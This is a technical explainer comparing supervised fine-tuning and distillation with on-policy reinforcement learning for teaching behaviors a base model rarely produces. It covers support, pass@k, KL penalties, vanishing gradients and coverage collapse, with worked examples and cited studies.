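# Adding behaviors that a base model almost never produces: supervised fine-tuning and distillation compared with on-policy reinforcement learning

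## What it means for a behavior to lie outside a model's support

Developers first pretrain a large language model on a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency. They then post-train it, usually on far less data, to shape how it answers, such as whether it follows instructions, writes out its reasoning, calls a calculator or checks its own work. The two main approaches to post-training are to have the model imitate answers from another source, or to have it produce its own answers and use a reward to strengthen the good ones. The choice matters most when developers want a behavior that the starting model almost never produces, because imitation supplies examples of the behavior, while a reward can strengthen it only after the model has produced it. Researchers have studied this problem mostly on open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, code and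 puzzles, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to other models and tasks.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model takes a prompt and writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the generating program draws one token according to them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore treat a model as a probability distribution over complete answers to each prompt. Any kind of training moves probability from some answers to others.

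The base model is the model before the training under discussion. Usually it has only been pretrained, but some studies start from a model that has already gone through fine-tuning or distillation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each next token in a set of example answers, or demonstrations. It minimizes the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the model's probability of demonstration y given prompt x. Distillation is SFT on answers from a stronger model, the teacher. The loss is the same whether people, a search program or a teacher wrote the demonstrations. For this reason, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that any comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning is ill-defined unless the source of the demonstrations is specified.

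In on-policy reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers, called rollouts, and a reward function scores them. The update uses only those samples. The *policy* is the distribution being trained. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for RL in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a known one or running unit tests, instead of a learned model of human preferences.

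Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the most common RL method in this literature. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. In the common version that *AgentMath* (2025) sets out, each answer's weight is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This weight determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the answer's probability. If one answer in a group of eight is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the seven wrong ones earn 0, the correct answer gets a weight of about +2.6 and the wrong ones about −0.4 each. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero.

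Many RL objectives also subtract a KL penalty from the average reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the base model. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, so training mostly reweights answers the reference already gives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the penalty as part of standard GRPO, while *AgentMath* leaves it out to encourage exploration.

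### Strict support and accessible support

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Under this strict definition, almost nothing lies outside a language model's support. A softmax with finite logits gives every token a positive probability. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?*, every finite answer that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1%, has a probability of 10^−200, so it belongs to the strict support even though nobody will ever see the model produce it. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, also has a softmax, so its strict support contains a correct solution to any problem whose solution fits in its output. Wu and colleagues nonetheless think RLVR is unlikely to draw advanced reasoning out of such a model.

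Some decoding settings do set probabilities to exactly zero, because they discard the least likely tokens at each step. Theorists often assume full support, as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) does for its reference model. This assumption is mild for a proof, but it doesn't show what the model will produce in a week of sampling.

Li and Liu therefore work with *accessible support*, the set of behaviors that a model can produce in practice with limited sampling, search and optimization, and with a limit on how far it can move from the base model. They offer it as a diagnostic concept with no single agreed measure.

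Wu and colleagues define support for each question in a way that researchers can measure. Let s be the probability that one sampled answer to a question passes the check, counting all correct answers together, under a stated temperature and decoding rule. The question is accessible at threshold ε if s exceeds ε. Because s can't be observed directly, they also define an observed set, which contains the questions for which at least one of n samples passes. A question enters this set with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, so a question with s far below 1/n rarely enters. Two runs of the same model can therefore produce somewhat different observed sets even though s has not changed for any question.

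The threshold is a convention. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, suggest an ε between 10^−2 and 10^−3. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, instead consider which successful answers are likely enough to appear within a training run's fixed rollout budget. This criterion applies more directly to RL. When s is 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success.

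### Four regimes

Li and Liu call training *capability elicitation* when it makes accessible behaviors more reliable, and *capability creation* when it changes which behaviors are accessible. They distinguish four regimes between the easiest and the hardest case.

In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already produces the behavior readily and the training data contain many examples of it. A typical case is following a requested answer format. SFT and RL both make the behavior more consistent, and the choice between them depends largely on cost and stability.

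Tail behaviors are rare in a single attempt but appear under repeated sampling. Wu and colleagues tested a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on a dice puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a collection of procedurally generated tasks. The model solved none of the questions with four samples each, 48% with 1,024 and all of them with 8,192. If RL then taught it to solve these puzzles in a few attempts, the skill would look new compared with the four-sample baseline, but the 8,192-sample baseline would show that training had only amplified an existing ability. Wu and colleagues also prove that reweighting by reward can by itself move a question across the threshold ε, so the same update may count as elicitation at one threshold and as an expansion of access at another. A claim that training created a capability therefore means little unless it states the sampling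 budget.

Behaviors behind a barrier require a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, as in a long task with several tool calls. If each of ten steps succeeds one time in ten, the whole chain succeeds once in ten billion attempts, so sampling complete answers is impractical. A procedure that can check each step and continue from the successful ones needs only about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. This is why Li and Liu emphasize search, rewards for intermediate steps, and interaction with tools. These change how the model arrives at an answer, whereas a reward on the final answer alone provides no training signal when no sampled answer succeeds. The line between a tail and a barrier is not sharp, since a barrier also appears as a very small probability of success. In practice, the two differ in whether partial progress can be recognized and kept.

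The last regime is the unsupported one. An example is a random 20-digit access code that appears nowhere in the training data. An automatic check could recognize the right code immediately, but a model guessing at random would produce it only once in 10^20 attempts on average. Li and Liu define this regime as a base-model probability of exactly zero, which they acknowledge a softmax almost never produces. Their looser definition is more useful. Under it, a behavior is unsupported if the current model, budget and training process can't reach it because neither demonstrations nor sampled answers contain it. By that definition, a few demonstrations containing the code would take it out of the unsupported regime for SFT, but RL from the model's own samples would be no closer to reaching it.

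The scheme is conceptual, and Li and Liu report no experiment that sorts behaviors into the four regimes. For tails, at least, they say the classification could be settled by checking whether the base model produces the behavior under a larger sampling budget.

### Pass@k, and what zero successes prove

The usual measurement for this purpose is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then for that problem

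pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. With p at 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@256 is 92%. In practice researchers estimate the score from n samples, of which c are correct. Putting the observed rate c/n into the formula gives figures that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplies the standard correction, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

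If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, Kim and colleagues label the question "out-of-distribution", and they explicitly state the label's limits. The largest success rate p compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^256 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.012. The 256 failures therefore show only that the model succeeds less than about once in 85 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% on a problem would fail all 256 attempts in 28% of such tests. In GRPO training with eight rollouts per group, it would produce a correct answer to that problem in roughly one group out of 25, often enough for the reward to reinforce correct answers if the run returns to the problem many times.

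The upper bound on p is about 3 divided by the number of samples, so it shrinks slowly as failures accumulate and never reaches zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures, p is below about 0.00037.

Success at a large k is also ambiguous. Many researchers, and *AGPO* (2026), treat pass@k at large k as a model's "reasoning boundary". In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object that the score tends to 1 as k grows for any p above zero, so lucky guesses count as ability. On a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, their starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, reached a pass@k of 1 at 8,192 samples. Uniform guessing among 30 values already gives a pass@100 of about 97%. They propose Cover@τ instead, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the samples is correct. The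 objection is strongest where answers are short numbers and much weaker where a program has to pass a set of tests.

Pass@k describes sampling from the current model, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that it does not predict or bound what the model can achieve after training.

### Strings, kinds of behavior and solved problems

When researchers say something is absent from a model's output, they may mean one of three things. The narrowest is an exact string. Its absence means very little, because a 200-token answer with an average probability of 80% per token has a total probability of around 10^−20, so even a model that consistently writes good answers will almost certainly never write that exact one.

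A class of behavior, such as checking one's work or wrapping a calculation in the format that a tool expects, includes very many strings, so its total probability can be substantial even when each string's is negligible. Measuring that probability requires a visible marker. Kim and colleagues count words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of reflection, and Wei and colleagues sort answers by whether they open with a step-by-step derivation or with the answer itself. Wei and colleagues also found that RL on instruction-following tasks could change how a model opened its answers to competition mathematics problems. The first tokens that came to dominate had average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4% in the two base models. Even at 0.4%, about one rollout in 250 starts that way, so these openings are within reach of ordinary training.

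The ability to solve a problem is different again, because a model may reach the right answer by many routes and in many styles. Most experiments measure this ability because a program can check a final number or run unit tests far more easily than it can recognize a way of reasoning. However, a model that can solve a problem may still fail the check because it lacks a habit, such as writing answers in the expected format. On several puzzles, Wu and colleagues had to clean up the base model's output before scoring it, for example by converting scientific notation into the form the checker expected; otherwise, numerically correct answers would have counted as failures. Checkers can also accept wrong answers, which matters when the sampling budget is large. If a checker wrongly accepted one answer in 5,000, at the same rate on every question, about 80% of the questions that a model cannot solve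 would still show at least one "success" in 8,192 samples.

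## Why reinforcement learning struggles where imitation does not

An example shows why RL has much more trouble than SFT teaching a behavior that the base model almost never produces. Suppose a prompt has exactly one correct answer, which depends on six choices the base model rarely makes, such as the steps of an unfamiliar method of proof. At each choice, the model writes the right token with probability 0.1 if it got the earlier ones right, and it writes the rest of the answer without error. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.1^6, or one in a million. An automatic check gives this answer a reward of 1 and every other answer a reward of 0.

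RL can fail to teach this answer because the KL penalty discourages movement away from the reference model and because the update can use only answers that the model samples. The penalty is the smaller obstacle.

### What the KL penalty allows

For a single prompt, let p0(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y and q(y) the trained model's probability. RL with a KL penalty looks for the distribution q that maximizes

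Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p0(y)]

where the sums run over all answers and the probabilities q(y) add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, the derivative with respect to each q(y) is zero when

R(y) − β log[q(y)/p0(y)] − β − λ = 0.

Only R(y) and the logarithm differ between answers, so the logarithm must equal R(y)/β plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

p_β(y) = p0(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

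where Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Li and Liu, who take this formula from earlier work on RL, also write it as a comparison between two answers a and b, which removes Z:

log[p_β(a)/p_β(b)] = log[p0(a)/p0(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β.

A rare answer starts with negative log-odds, which its reward advantage divided by β has to offset. In the example, the log-odds of the correct answer against all other answers combined start at −13.8, and the reward adds 1/β. The optimum then depends on β as follows.

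| β | Probability of the correct answer at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00027% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.0724 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

The jump between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05 occurs because the KL penalty for moving all the probability onto the correct answer falls below the reward of 1. This move produces a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, so the penalty is 1.38 at β = 0.1 and 0.69 at β = 0.05. Li and Liu note that behavior can therefore change suddenly under RL even though training has only reweighted what the reference model already produced.

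So a weak penalty does not rule out a one-in-a-million answer, or even a much rarer one. If the answer takes twelve unusual choices instead of six, its probability falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, but the β at which it reaches a probability of 50% only halves, to about 0.036.

If p0(y) is exactly zero, then p0(y) exp(R(y)/β) is also zero for every β, and any positive probability on y would make the KL divergence infinite. However, this almost never happens with a language model that samples from its full softmax distribution.

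When a prompt has several correct answers, the formula preserves their relative probabilities under the base model. Suppose the base model also produces a correct answer by an ordinary method with probability 1%. Both answers earn a reward of 1, so the reward term in the log-odds cancels, and the ordinary answer remains 10,000 times as likely as the unusual one at every β. Wu and colleagues show that this holds even as the penalty goes to zero. In that limit, the optimum is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. A reward for correctness alone therefore does not favor a new method over a familiar one that also works.

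### What happens when no sampled answer succeeds

The optimum describes where training would end if the optimizer could weigh every possible answer. In practice, RL estimates its direction from rollouts. The gradient of the average reward J is

∇J = E[R(y) ∇log q(y)]

where E is the average over answers y from the model itself. Training replaces this average with one over a finite sample. If every sampled answer earns a reward of 0, every term is zero. GRPO's weights are then all zero as well. The KL penalty adds nothing at the start of training either, since the model is still identical to its reference.

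Suppose a training run uses 800 rollouts on the example prompt, in 100 groups of eight. The probability that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^800, or about 0.08%. A 50% chance of at least one success would take about 693,000 rollouts, and a 95% chance about 3 million. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy gives the correct answer 99.8% of the time, but a run with 800 rollouts will almost certainly get no signal toward that answer.

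Real training budgets fall short of these figures. In *Bellman Policy Optimization*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 400 steps, with 256 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, for a total of about 1.6 million rollouts. If a run of that size covered 10,000 problems evenly, each problem would get about 164 rollouts, and a one-in-a-million answer to a given problem would have about a 0.016% chance of appearing. If all 10,000 problems had correct answers that rare, the run would produce fewer than two successes on average.

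After a single success, GRPO would strengthen all six choices, but the full answer would still be rare. Suppose the update doubled the probability of each choice from 0.1 to 0.2, a very large change for one step. The full answer would then have a probability of 64 in a million, and the next success would take about 15,600 more rollouts on average. In the meantime, updates on other prompts could reverse the gain.

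#### The expected gradient

More sampling reduces the noise in the estimate, but the true gradient is also tiny. In the example, the average reward equals the probability of the correct answer, which is the product of the six token probabilities. For a softmax, the derivative of this product with respect to the logit of one correct token is

(probability of the whole answer) × (1 − probability of that token) = 10^−6 × 0.9.

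GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a rare success more weight. With groups of eight, however, this multiplies the expected gradient by only about 2.6, and the gradient still shrinks in proportion to the probability of the successful answer.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result. For a given prompt, the length of the expected reward gradient is at most

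6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where L is the answer length, γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. If nearly all answers earn the same reward, σ is small and the gradient nearly vanishes, no matter how poor that reward is. The bound is loose in the six-choice example, where σ is 0.001 and σ^(2/3) is 0.01, far above the exact factor of one in a million. Its value lies in its generality, since it covers any bounded reward. Razin and colleagues also extend it to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older RL method whose clipped update GRPO adopts.

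They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation datasets. Three datasets contained many prompts whose rewards were low and barely varied between answers, and RL hardly improved the rewards on those prompts. The problem remained in controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration as the cause. A higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not solve it. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, but the prompts with varied rewards still dominate that gradient. A short round of SFT before RL worked better. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts let RL reach 96% of the reward that it reached after SFT on all of them. Both models are small and date from 2019, but the proof does not depend on model size.

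### What a demonstration supplies

SFT, by contrast, trains on a correct answer that contains all six unusual tokens, and computes the model's probability for each one given the correct tokens before it. The model never has to reach the sixth choice by itself, which it would do only once in 100,000 attempts. The loss is the sum of six terms of −log 0.1, or 13.8 nats. For each correct token, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit has magnitude 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

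With only one correct answer, the expected RL gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by the model's current probability of that answer. If that probability is one in a million, the RL gradient points in the same direction but is a million times smaller. The SFT gradient with respect to a demonstrated token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is largest when the model is least likely to produce that token.

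A demonstration also provides more information than a pass-or-fail reward. In this example, the demonstration carries about 20 bits (13.8 nats) that the base model lacks. The reward carries at most one bit, and because failure is almost certain here, it averages about 0.00002 bits per rollout.

SFT avoids the search for correct answers only because a person, a stronger model or a search program has already found the answers that its dataset contains.

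#### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, put the same relationship into the notation of RL. For a prompt with demonstration d, they rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own answers:

∇L = −E[(1/q(y)) × 1[y = d] × ∇log q(y)].

The term 1[y = d] acts as a reward of 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The factor 1/q(y) is an importance weight, which corrects for drawing answers from the model instead of the dataset. In the example, the model would produce the demonstration once in a million samples, and the weight would multiply that success by a million. The weight exactly cancels the low probability of sampling the demonstration, so the SFT gradient does not shrink as the answer becomes rarer.

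This equality holds on average, but it does not describe how SFT runs. A program that sampled from the model and applied the weight would go hundreds of thousands of rollouts without producing the demonstration, then make an enormous update. SFT takes the demonstration directly from the dataset, so it does not depend on the model sampling it.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues believe the inverse-probability weight destabilizes training and harms generalization. Their alternative, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability of that token and holds this factor constant when computing the gradient. Applying this correction to whole answers would cancel the factor of a million and leave a gradient as small as RL's, but DFT applies it token by token, which reduces the push on each of the six logits only from 0.9 to 0.09.

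The table shows how much this matters in an idealized case where each of the six correct tokens has its own adjustable logit, all other logits stay fixed, and the learning rate is 1. It gives the number of steps until each token has a probability of 0.9, at which point the model produces the whole answer 53% of the time.

| Training signal | Initial push on each correct logit | Steps |
|---|---|---|
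| SFT | 0.9 | 13 |
| DFT, token by token | 0.09 | 27 |
| Exact expected reward gradient | 0.0000009 | about 216,000 |

The last row overstates how well RL would do, because it assumes exact averages over all possible answers at every step. Real training would have to estimate those averages from rollouts that almost never succeed.

DFT does well here because no single token is very improbable. If all the improbability came from one token with a probability of one in a million, SFT would need about 25 steps in the same calculation and DFT about a million. The inverse-probability weight is therefore most useful for teaching a token that the base model almost never writes, and much less useful for teaching a chain of moderately unusual tokens.

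#### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Researchers often describe the contrast by the direction of the KL divergence. KL(a‖b) is the average of log[a(y)/b(y)] over answers drawn from a, so swapping a and b gives a different quantity.

Minimizing the SFT loss is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence, KL(demonstrations‖model), which is an average over the demonstrations. If the dataset contains an answer that the model almost never gives, that answer adds a large term to the loss, and training can reduce the term only by making the answer more likely.

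KL-penalized RL uses the *reverse* direction. Its objective equals β log Z − β KL(q‖p_β), so maximizing it minimizes the divergence of the trained model q from the optimum p_β. This divergence is an average over the trained model's own answers. At β = 0.05, the base model in the example is 6.2 nats from the optimum, nearly all because of the missing probability on the correct answer. But log[p0(y)/p_β(y)] is the same, 6.2, for every wrong answer. A batch of wrong answers is therefore enough to tell that the model is far from the optimum, but not which way to move it.

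### The support-preservation theorem

In the first version of *The Invisible Leash*, from July 2025, Wu and colleagues turned the sampling argument into a theorem. Under the theorem, if RLVR uses standard on-policy updates, a correct answer with a probability of exactly zero in the base model still has zero probability after training, so the trained model's strict support on correct answers is contained in the base model's.

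The proof is by induction over updates. Training starts with the base model, so the trained model has the same support as the base model at first. If a correct answer has zero probability at some step, the model can't sample it, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Wu and colleagues conclude that its probability is still zero after the update. As a corollary, they show that the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's in the limit of infinitely many samples.

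The last step of the proof works if training can adjust each answer's probability separately, as in a table. In a neural network, all answers share the same parameters, so an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of others that the model did not sample. The theorem also rules out little in a softmax model, because no answer starts with a probability of exactly zero. The corollary's limit is so 1 for both models on any problem whose correct answer they can write. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in the same version that exact zeros are rare and that an answer with negligible probability may become more likely during training.

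They therefore added a second theorem for answers that are merely rare. It considers one update that gives a share g of the probability to exploration and reweights the rest by reward. If the current model's KL divergence from the base model is at most δ, and the base model gives an answer a probability of at most τ, the answer's new probability is at most

g + (1 − g) exp(1/β) (τ + √(2δ)).

(Their paper uses β for the inverse of what it means here.) With no exploration, β = 0.1, τ at one in a million and δ = 0, the bound is 2.2%, which matches the optimum in the example. The bound weakens quickly as the model moves from its starting point. If δ is 0.01 nats, the bound exceeds 3,000 at β = 0.1, which excludes nothing. Even at β = 1, a much stronger penalty, it allows a probability of up to 38%. The theorem therefore gives a meaningful limit only when the penalty is strong and the model has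 barely moved.

In the 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues make a more careful claim. They analyze exact reweighting by a pass-or-fail reward with a fixed reference, and show that it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1. The reweighting leaves the strict support unchanged, even when it moves a question past the accessibility threshold. They also prove that it cannot lower expected pass@k for any k.

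This result contradicts part of the 2025 argument. The first version claimed that reweighting always makes the output less varied and could reduce pass@k at large k. The revision gives a counterexample to the claim about variety. If a wrong answer has a probability of 90% and the correct one 10%, reweighting can bring both to 50%, which raises the entropy, a measure of variety, from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. Wu and colleagues still find that real RL-trained models stop solving more questions than they start solving. Exact reweighting can't produce such losses, so they must have another cause, such as training on finite samples.

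### Premises that can fail

The six-choice example depends on five premises, and some experiments in which RL went beyond its base model broke one or more of them.

The calculation leaves out any effect of training on other prompts. Training on easier problems may make the same unusual choices more likely here too. Because the six probabilities multiply, a moderate increase in each has a large effect. If each rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the whole answer becomes 729 times as likely, and 800 rollouts find it with a probability of 44%. Training on other prompts can also make these choices less likely. If the probability of each falls to 0.05, the whole answer becomes 1/64 as likely.

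It also assumes an all-or-nothing reward. In a group of eight answers, at least one would have the first choice right 57% of the time, so a check that gave partial credit for each correct choice would let training strengthen that choice before moving on to the next. The difficulty is finding a check that measures real progress.

The third premise is that the reference model stays fixed. Song and colleagues, and Chen, Tao and colleagues in *MInTRL* (2026), derive their methods from updates that penalize distance from the current model instead of the original base model. Each exact update then adds another 1/β to the log-odds of the correct answer. At β = 1, one update raises its probability only from 1 to 2.7 in a million, but fourteen updates raise it to 55%. A reference reset, which periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, has a similar effect at longer intervals.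 Both changes relax the KL penalty, but neither helps the model sample its first success.

Outside information can make correct answers easier to sample. In MInTRL, a second model checks each answer as the trained model writes it and replaces any faulty passage with a short correction, from which the trained model continues. If such corrections supplied three of the six choices, the model would have to find only the other three. Its chance of success per rollout would rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the chance that at least one of 800 rollouts succeeded would be 55%. Chen, Tao and colleagues prove a general form of this estimate. If the model gives every correct next token a probability of at least ν, then supplying N tokens can expose answers up to (1/ν)^N times less likely than those it would find alone. Their deliberately simplified analysis assumes that each correction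 is right. It also sets a lower limit on an answer's probability, below which the model can no longer learn from it reliably, so supplying more tokens does not always help.

Finally, the example assumes a fixed sampling budget. A developer could in principle sample 3 million answers to one prompt, which would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Song and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer, and at that length 3 million answers would total about 49 billion tokens for a single problem. Each further choice with a probability of 0.1 multiplies the number of answers needed by ten, so a hundredfold increase in the budget makes up for only two more such choices.

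## How training on its own samples can lose rare correct answers

On-policy RL can also fail to learn an answer that the base model gives fairly often, because training changes the distribution it samples from. If early training makes the best answer rare, later training has to recover it with gradients as tiny as if the answer had been rare from the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* and prove that it can happen even when the base model is good and the gradients are exact.

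### Response coverage and best-of-N sampling

Huang and colleagues measure a model by its response coverage,

C = E[1/s(x)]

where s(x) is the probability that one sampled answer to prompt x earns the highest reward available for that prompt, and E is the average over prompts. On average, the model needs 1/s(x) samples to produce its first optimal answer, so a smaller C is better. Hard prompts dominate the average. If a model gives an optimal answer to one prompt half the time and to another 1% of the time, C is (2 + 100)/2 = 51, even though its average success rate is 25.5%.

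Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the base model, without any training, and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it fails only if none of the N is optimal. For one prompt, the probability of this is (1 − s)^N, which is at most 1/(Ns). Averaging over prompts gives a failure rate of at most C/N, so C/ε samples per prompt are enough to keep failures below ε. In the two-prompt example, this bound gives 5,100 samples to keep failures below 1%, although 390 are enough. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every mix of prompts, but the number of samples needed still depends on the base model's coverage.

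Huang and colleagues ask whether RL can match this. They call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows at most polynomially with the base model's C and with 1/ε, where ε is now the allowed gap to the best possible average reward. Unlike best-of-N, which always samples from the base model, RL samples from the model in training, whose coverage may get worse.

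### How the best answer loses ground

This example is simpler than the problem Huang and colleagues use in their proof. A prompt has one best answer with a reward of 1, one good answer with a reward of 0.9, and a very large pool of bad answers with a reward of 0. The base model gives the best answer 10% of the time, the good one 40% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, so the average reward J is 0.46.

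REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build, repeatedly moves the model along the gradient of the average reward. If every answer has its own logit, a step with learning rate α changes the logit of answer i by

α p_i (r_i − J)

where p_i is the answer's current probability and r_i its reward. The best answer gets a push of 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054 and the good one 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.176. Each bad answer is so improbable that its logit barely moves. The good answer gains on all the others, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer loses probability along with the bad ones.

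The table follows this process for small steps and exact gradients. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Approximate training time | Best | Good | Bad, all together | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 18 | 2.9% | 87.1% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 130 | 0.33% | 98.7% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1,200 | 0.036% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 |

The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that curve would see a successful run that had levelled off. Meanwhile, the best answer's probability falls to about one in 140 billion before it starts to recover. The recovery takes an enormous number of steps because each update raises the probability in proportion to its current value. Before training, best-of-N would have found the answer in ten samples on average.

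Exact reweighting by reward always shifts the odds toward the better of two answers, but the gradient step has an extra factor p_i, which favors answers that are already common. SFT on the best answer would avoid this problem because it pushes harder on a demonstrated answer the rarer that answer is. Huang and colleagues describe the same contrast by the shape of the objective. For a model that is linear in fixed features, the SFT loss is convex, so it has no misleading plateaus, while the average reward is not concave.

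### The theorem

For any ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a one-prompt problem with a base coverage of 6. The best answer earns 1 and starts at a probability of 1/6, a second answer earns 1 − 3ε and starts at 1/3, and about 1/ε worthless answers share the remaining half. They run REINFORCE with exact gradients, a separate logit for each answer, a learning rate α of at most 1/5, and a KL penalty of any strength or none. Suppose the model is within ε of the best possible reward from step T onward. Then at some earlier step t its coverage C_t satisfied

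e^(1/(4√ε))/7 < C_t ≤ 3e^(1/(4√ε))

and T is at least e^(1/(4√ε))/(630α√ε). The average reward rises throughout the collapse.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on these constants. At ε = 0.01, it guarantees only that C_t exceeds 1.7 at some point, which the starting value of 6 already satisfies. At ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.2, the best answer's probability falls below one in ten billion, and training needs at least 57 billion steps. But the second answer then earns 0.9997, so settling for it loses almost no reward. The proven bound is strongest when the reward gap is smallest, although the illustration shows that a deep collapse can also happen with a gap of 0.1.

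### Why a KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent it

A penalty that pulls the model back toward the base model limits how much the model can improve, even if it protects answers that the base model gives often. In the theorem's problem, the best answer starts half as likely as the second and must end at least twice as likely, so its odds relative to the second must rise at least fourfold. The KL-regularized optimum shifts the log-odds by the reward difference, here 3ε, divided by the penalty's weight β. So 3ε/β must be at least log 4, which means β can be at most about 2.2ε.

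In the illustration, β must be at most 0.048 for the best answer to end up twice as likely as the good one. At β = 0.048, a tenfold drop in the best answer's probability adds only 0.11 to its effective reward, and the gradient multiplies this correction by the answer's reduced probability. In the second row of the table, without the penalty, the good answer's logit gets a push 14 times as large as the best answer's. With the penalty, the push is 8 times as large. Setting β = 1 would prevent the collapse, but the best answer's probability would then reach only 15.5% at the optimum.

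A weak penalty helps, but the proven minimum number of steps is still exponential. It grows as e^(1/(4√ε)) with the penalty and much faster, as e^(1/(16ε)), without one.

In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar conflict at the token level. Raising the probability of a sampled correct token lowers the probability of every alternative. Lowering the probability of a wrong token doesn't undo this, because the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the dominant token gains most. They call the resulting loss irreversible. This is true in practice for a short run, but not strictly, since the answer in the illustration eventually recovers.

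Wang and colleagues' alternative to the KL penalty applies only when an answer fails. It shifts probability toward the eight tokens that the reference model ranks highest, excluding the faulty token. On mathematics benchmarks with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, they report pass@1 gains of up to 6% over training with a KL penalty, and a recovery of 1.5% to 3.3% in pass@k.

### What reference resets add

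Huang and colleagues keep the penalty strong but periodically reset the reference to the current model. In the illustration, the exact optimum at β = 1 raises the probability of the best answer from 10% to 15.5% and that of the good answer from 40% to 56%. This optimum becomes the new reference, and the next optimum improves on it. After 50 exact updates, the best answer has a probability of 97%.

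After t exact updates, the probability of each answer y is proportional to p0(y) exp(t r(y)/β), where p0 is the base model's distribution, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. The model's reward is then at most β log(C)/t below the best possible, where C is the base model's coverage, and the best answer never becomes less likely from one update to the next. Each update is also easier to compute than the full problem, because a strong penalty keeps the target close to the current model, so the best answer can't become rare during the update.

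Real training only approximates these updates, and errors can accumulate. The main positive theorem in Huang and colleagues' paper says how small the errors must be. If each of T updates ends within a KL divergence of

1/(64 C T² log(eT))

of its exact target, the final gap is at most β log(2C)/T. For most prompts, every model along the way also gives an optimal answer at least half as often as the base model. With T = 100, "most" means at least 79% of prompts, and with C = 6 the tolerance is about 0.00000005 nats. Common practice is far from this. According to Huang and colleagues, developers often take only one to four gradient steps per update, and many omit the penalty. Whether PPO's clipping can preserve coverage without a penalty is an open question.

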